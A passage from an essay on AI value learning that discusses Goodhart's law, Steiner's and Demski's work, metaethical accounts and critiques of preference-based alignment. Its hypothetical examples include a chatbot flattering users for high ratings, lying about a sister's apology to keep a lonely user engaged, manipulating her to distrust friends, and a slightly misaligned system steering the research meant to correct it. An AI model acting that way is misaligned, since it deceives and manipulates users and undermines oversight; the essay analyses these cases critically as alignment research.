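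The approach suits instructions and written complaints better than return visits, because when the woman opens the chatbot out of habit, she isn't trying to communicate anything.

### Does interpretation have to improve at every level?

Shah doubts that a learner needs all of Demski's levels. A roughly right interpretation of feedback may produce good results, and simply treating feedback as uncertain often helps. Shah suspects this is why Boltzmann rationality works as well as it does, since it never treats one choice as proof of what somebody wants. A trained system may also learn to interpret people better than the formula used to train it. In the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Shah suggests that a language model trained on simple comparisons could learn to follow instructions as people mean them. Engineers could limit such a system to approved kinds of situations, have it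 fall back on a safe routine in others, and approve more kinds as their methods improved.

Demski replies that the Boltzmann model, taken far enough, leads to badly wrong conclusions, because it assumes that the option people choose most often is the one they value most. This assumption fails wherever most people make the same mistake. Demski also worries that a system only slightly more capable than any human, with slightly wrong values, could steer the research meant to correct it.

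Shah's approach depends on people noticing when an interpretation fails. They would soon notice if a chatbot gave recipes in the wrong units, but they are less likely to notice flattery, because the ratings stay high. Being able to reinterpret old ratings would be most useful in the case of flattery.

Shah also doubts that people can give good feedback at high levels. The woman can say whether a reply helped her, but if asked how a system should choose between methods of interpreting such answers, she would probably overlook things that would be obvious to her in a concrete case. Demski wants the system to work out what feedback people would have given if they had more working memory, and to learn this partly from the advice they do give. To do so, it has to separate the limits of people's reasoning from the judgments they would stand by, which is the problem of separating planner from reward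 again, applied to people's opinions about learning.

There appear to be no experiments on how much of this matters in practice. Saarinen planned a small test of the three approaches in the 2024 review, but no results seem to have followed. Nobody appears to have built a recursive quantilizer either.

Demski's later additions to the series *Pointing at Normativity* remain theoretical. One of them compares beliefs to prices in a betting market. Normally a judge settles the bets, as evidence does in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Demski instead treats the judge as a trader with unlimited money. Less trustworthy sources of evidence get limited funds, so they can move a price but can also go broke. Here, the woman's thumbs-up would raise the price of "she values reassurance" at first, but would lose influence if her later reports and choices kept contradicting it.

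In mathematics, proofs can bring people who start with different hunches to agreement. A commenter objects that philosophical questions have no equivalent of proof, so traders who start with different intuitions may settle permanently on different prices, even if the question has a right answer.

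## Whether there are true values for signals to miss

A person's values could be definite even if no signal reveals them without interpretation. Similarly, no instrument directly measures the age of the universe. Astronomers estimate that it is about 13.8 billion years old by interpreting ancient microwave radiation and other observations using a theory of how the universe expanded. If that theory were wrong, their estimate would be wrong, but the universe's actual age would be the same.

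The length of Britain's coast depends on people's methods in a different way. A surveyor with a short ruler follows more bays and headlands than one with a long ruler, and so gets a longer coast. Neither has made a mistake, because the coast has no exact length until somebody chooses a ruler. The woman's values could be like the age of the universe, which people can get wrong, or like the coast's length, where part of the answer comes from a choice.

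### Goodhart's law without a true value

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once somebody tries hard to increase it. In the usual notation, V is the true value and U is the proxy. The AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner gives the example of trainers who rewarded dolphins with fish for each piece of rubbish they removed from a pool. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces, so they delivered more pieces (U) without making the pool any cleaner (V).

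A little arithmetic shows one way this happens. Suppose U = V + ε, where ε is random error, and V and ε are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. Among plans with a score of u, the average V is

u × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of ε).

If both variances are 1, plans that score 4 are worth 2 on average. The highest-scoring plan is still the best choice if every plan's error has the same variance. But if a familiar plan scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and a strange plan scores 4 with an error variance of 3, the familiar plan is worth 2.4 on average and the strange one only 1. A system that maximises U would pick the wrong plan.

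This calculation takes V for granted. In a series of essays called *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner argues that people have no such V, and that extracting values from a person is always "a theory-laden act of inference". In the woman's case, somebody would have to choose:

- which situations to learn from, such as evenings when she is lonely or evenings when her friends are free;
- which physical system has the values, such as the woman alone or the woman together with the phone she reaches for by habit;
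- whether to infer her values from what she does, what she says or how her brain works;
- what to do when the results conflict, as her enjoyment and her regret do;
- how to extend the results to things she has never faced, such as a chatbot that knows her better than her friends do.

Steiner thinks that different choices can give very different results, and that no way of making them is privileged.

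Steiner's version of Goodhart's law therefore compares models of what a person values. One model takes the place of U, and other reasonable models take the place of V, especially those that people find obvious when they discuss the matter. The law then describes how optimising for one model can make it diverge from the others. The dolphin story is still an example of the law, since any reasonable model of the trainers' values includes wanting a clean pool.

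Steiner wants an AI to choose among models by learning how people would like it to model them. This is circular, because the AI has to interpret people to find out how they want it to interpret them. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay in the series, accepts this circularity and sets the goal of landing somewhere in the "fuzzy blob" of values that an observer could attribute to people. It leaves several problems unsolved, including how to compare preferences across different models.

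Whether V exists could affect what a system does. Suppose an AI has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine give a strange new meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000. The average is 101.8, far above the 8 that all ten give an ordinary dinner. Steiner argues that if exactly one model were true and the AI didn't know which, averaging would be right, so the AI should serve the strange meal. If no model is the true one, the score of 1,000 suggests that the tenth model no longer applies, and the AI should give more weight to the lower scores. But someone who believes in V could reach almost the same policy by assuming that a score of 1,000 out of 10 is probably an error.

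A commenter on the first essay objected that nothing in it rules out true values. The choices on Steiner's list show that values are hard to infer or define, but they could still exist. Steiner answered that the target was a naive picture in which people have a utility function and an AI's results can be judged against it. Steiner sees the big question as how to talk formally about misalignment without such a standard. The commenter still found it confusing to call the picture wrong while arguing only that it was hard to apply, and Steiner agreed that this needed to be clearer. The commenter also pointed out that Goodhart's law shows proxies are dangerous even if true values exist, and that if they don't, the problem is worse or at least different.

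The commenter is right that the list doesn't prove there are no true values. Steiner also needs the premise that no fact about the person settles the choices. *Goodhart: Endgame* nearly supplies this premise by suggesting that even the exact state of someone's brain may allow different inferences about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't establish it, because the theorem concerns only what behaviour leaves open. The premise is plausible for exact weights, such as how many comforting evenings would make up for a lost friendship, but much less plausible for whether the woman would rather not be in agony.

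### What could make a claim about values true?

What the woman values is a question about her psychology. It is easily confused with the question of what is good for her, or good in general. The accounts below differ in how closely they connect the two questions.

| Account | What there is to get right | Role of human signals | What has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | What is good, whatever anyone thinks | Fallible evidence, if people can detect what is good | The moral facts |
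| Ideal-advisor view | What she would want if she were informed and reflective | Evidence of the wants from which she would start reflecting | Her idealised self |
| Constructivism | What follows from her standpoint, or what people would agree to under specified conditions | Evidence of what the standpoint or agreement starts from | The outcome |
| Moderate indeterminacy | Whatever every reasonable interpretation of her supports | Data that each interpretation has to fit | The shared verdicts, and elsewhere a decision |

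All four can allow that true values exist, and that signals give access to them if the right theory connects the two. But none provides a theory-neutral ground truth or treats a raw signal as the final authority on human values.

**Moral realism.** The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* contrasts realism with constructivism and discusses the Euthyphro question, from Plato's dialogue, of whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. A realist thinks the woman would, on reflection, value her friendship with her sister because it is worth valuing, while a constructivist thinks it is worth valuing because her own standpoint supports it. Realism gives true values the firmest existence, since even unanimous, well-informed approval could be mistaken. This also makes it harder to explain how people could learn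 them. If moral facts don't depend on what people think, the company needs some reason to believe that people's ratings track them.

**Ideal-advisor views** hold that what is good for the woman is what a fully informed and clear-headed version of her would want for her actual self. This explains how she can be wrong about a thumbs-up, because she might withdraw it if she knew that the chatbot flattered everyone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions related proposals, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer. The paper describes it as far from clear how to put such ideas into practice.

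One difficulty is saying what the ideal conditions are. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that deciding what counts as "full information" requires value judgments from outside a person's preferences. The order of information may matter too. If the woman would side with her sister after hearing one set of arguments first, but against her after hearing the other set first, she has two sets of informed preferences that conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some changes of value don't come from learning or reasoning. A person's values may drift, or she may deliberately take up a new way of life, and her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones.

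**Constructivism.** According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, constructivists hold that what agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice makes normative claims true. The entry says the view is appealing because such truths would be independent of our actual judgments but still binding on us. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, prefers to define the view through the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already values things. On this definition, a claim about what such a person should do is true if it follows from that point of view. If the woman cares about honesty, she may have a reason to distrust flattery even if she never recognizes that reason.

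Kantian constructivists think that some moral requirements follow from the standpoint of any agent. Humean constructivists think that moral requirements depend on what the particular agent values, so a consistently cruel person might have no reason to stop being cruel. Versions of constructivism based on agreement have a problem like the one about full information, because somebody has to specify the conditions under which people agree. Conditions that require people to be fair already include a moral judgment, but without that requirement the strong may get whatever they ask for.

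**Moderate indeterminacy** is the view that the claim "A is better for this person than B" is true if every reasonable interpretation of the person ranks A above B, false if none does, and indeterminate otherwise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good. If she did think them equally good, a £1,000 bonus for staying would make her prefer to stay, and it may not.

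Some philosophers argue that such gaps are irrational because they leave a person open to a money pump, like the student with the two bets. She might swap "stay with the bonus" for "move", then "move" for "stay without the bonus", and end up £1,000 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. She would then refuse the second swap, without having to rank all her options.

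This account's weakness is that deciding which interpretations are "reasonable" takes judgment about people and about what matters. But it requires fewer assumptions than the others, and it can handle cases that are problems for them. For example, if two equally ideal advisors agree that the woman should make up with her sister but disagree about the chatbot, then on this account only the question about her sister has an answer.

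### From what people value to what a system should do

Even with a perfect record of what everyone values, the company couldn't deduce from that record alone what its chatbot should do. "She values her friendship with her sister" doesn't imply "the chatbot should protect that friendship" without another premise, such as "an assistant should help its users with what they value, within limits". Most people would probably accept some such premise, and the record might show that they do. But their acceptance would be another fact about what people value, and deducing what the chatbot should do from it would require a further premise. This is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Because of it, even a perfect signal could establish only what people value.

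The gap matters most when the recorded values are bad. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that group preferences and social norms may contain exclusion or domination. It concludes that social science can clarify which values a system follows, and whose they are, but can't determine by itself which values should govern the system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider annotators who judge whether text is harmful. If most of them don't notice antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their majority view won't flag them either.

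Some realists would narrow the gap. If Hewitt is right that the felt badness of pain is a real kind of badness, a complete description of people's experience would include some facts about what is bad. But somebody would still have to decide how a system should weigh one person's pain against another's freedom.

### Preferences as evidence of something else

Many alignment methods assume that a system should satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this family of views *preferentism* and argue that preferences are not basic enough to determine what a system should do.

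Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start with psychology. A preference only ranks two options and doesn't include the reason for the ranking. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs the results against each other where she can, and then decides. In the woman's case, she might judge one reply warmer and another more honest, and give warmth more weight because she has had a bad day. An observer who records only that she preferred the warm reply can't tell what she would prefer after a good day.

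Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that expected utility theory shows how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are worth having. Preferences also change over time and under other people's influence, so an instruction to satisfy a person's preferences doesn't specify which ones. They conclude that preferences are useful evidence about values but shouldn't be the target of alignment.

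They propose that a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. It should admit uncertainty about what its user wants, help her make hard choices without pretending to know the best option, respect her values as they change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. On this view, RLHF already does something similar in practice, because annotators judge answers by a standard such as helpfulness.

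Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone affected by a system should negotiate its standards. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could reasonably have a veto. Where negotiation is impractical, the system could follow standards that people *would* agree to. But this requires specifying the conditions for agreement, which is the same problem constructivists face.

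Other researchers have built on the proposal. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts the distinction between evidence and target, and notes that a deployed model optimises for a static snapshot of preferences while users and the world change. *Positive Alignment* (2026) accepts that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems approximate what everyone would agree to when they lack the time or computing power to work it out fully.

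Edelman and colleagues go further and call the idea that preferences are theory-neutral a "fiction". They argue that there are infinitely many comparisons a researcher could ask someone to make, and that choosing a few takes a theory of what matters. For example, a researcher who wants to find out whether a person values integrity has to know that a choice between truth and kindness is a good test of it. They recommend *thick* models of value, which record why people care about something and how their values support each other, but concede that few such models exist. Smart and colleagues, who took the critique of preferentism as a starting point, found thick descriptions of values in only 3 per cent of their 94 papers. Their readers agreed about what counted as thick or thin only 53 per cent of the time, so the distinction may be hard to apply.

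Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also reject preferentism, but they do not accept negotiation as the remedy. If the parties to a negotiation all accept bribery, they may agree on an assistant that helps people pay bribes. Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let values vary only within those limits. Some of these standards can be checked against the world. For example, a forecast turns out right or wrong regardless of what its readers thought of it.

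This objection is stronger against actual agreements than against hypothetical ones that nobody could reasonably reject, since victims of corruption could reasonably reject such an assistant. The fixed limits also don't avoid the gap between "is" and "ought". Facts can show whether a chatbot's claims are accurate, but not how much accuracy matters compared with comfort. To judge competence, Kazeev and Phan rely on the user's own goal, which somebody must still infer.

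### Can a system be misaligned without true values?

Even if no V exists, calling a system "misaligned" can mean more than that somebody dislikes what it does. Suppose the woman asks the chatbot to summarise a long message from her sister. The message is an apology, but the chatbot has learned that lonely users visit more often, so it describes the message as an insult. She gives the summary a thumbs-up. The chatbot is misaligned under an interpretation that stresses her feelings, because the lie hurts her, under one that stresses her relationships, because the lie damages them, and under one that stresses her stated wishes, because she asked for a summary and got a lie. It looks aligned only if her thumbs-up counts in its favour whatever she believed when she gave it. But she believed the summary was accurate, so her thumbs-up doesn't show that she preferred the lie to an accurate summary.

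Now suppose the chatbot is honest, and she knows how it works. She enjoys talking to it every evening, sees her friends half as often, and is content with this on most days. This arrangement is acceptable under an interpretation that stresses her present judgment, but not under one that stresses lasting friendships. There may be no fact about whether this chatbot is misaligned until somebody decides how much each consideration counts.

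The second case doesn't make the first any less clear. Britain's coast has no exact length, but it is longer than the Isle of Wight's when measured with any ruler a surveyor would use for both. Steiner wants AI systems to avoid pushing the world into situations where reasonable models of people conflict. A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* pointed out that this is sometimes impossible, because new technology can make every available option unfamiliar. An honest chatbot that people can talk to every evening is already an example of such technology.

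### Who has the last word on a person's values?

In the open cases, the woman herself is the obvious person to decide. She has to live with the result, and in deciding she may partly create a value, not just report one she already had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people sometimes change their values voluntarily, for example by practising an art in order to learn to appreciate it. If she says that her friends will come first from now on, she is partly making this true, so no observer could have found it in her earlier behaviour, however good their theory.

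But people can be wrong about values they already have. Kazeev and Phan cite psychological research finding that people commonly overestimate their abilities and their control over events, and that these illusions help keep them motivated. The woman may sincerely say that she values honesty and still resent every honest reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also draw on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's work on how people adapt their preferences to what is available. Someone with few friends may come to say that she never wanted many.

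A system that overruled people whenever it suspected self-deception would be dangerous too. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system trained only to produce good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. For example, exaggerating a treatment's chances of success makes patients more likely to stick to it. They therefore treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. The system may choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor would, but it may not make things up.

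Part of the conflict goes away if we separate being correct about one's values from having the right to decide. A doctor may think a patient misjudges what he will care about after an operation and still need his consent. Similarly, the company can doubt what the woman says about herself and still do as she asks.

Manipulation is harder to deal with, because a company whose chatbot has created a craving for flattery in a user can't justify feeding that craving by pointing to her consent. Edelman and colleagues distinguish changes that a person would endorse on reflection from those caused by outside pressure or manipulation. The company could tell her how it trained the chatbot, show her how her use has changed, and ask her again. If she still wants the flattery, that is good evidence that she values it. But the test depends on the information and advice she can draw on when she reflects.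 A chatbot that had spent a year teaching her to distrust her friends might pass easily, because she would no longer listen to the people most likely to notice what it had done.
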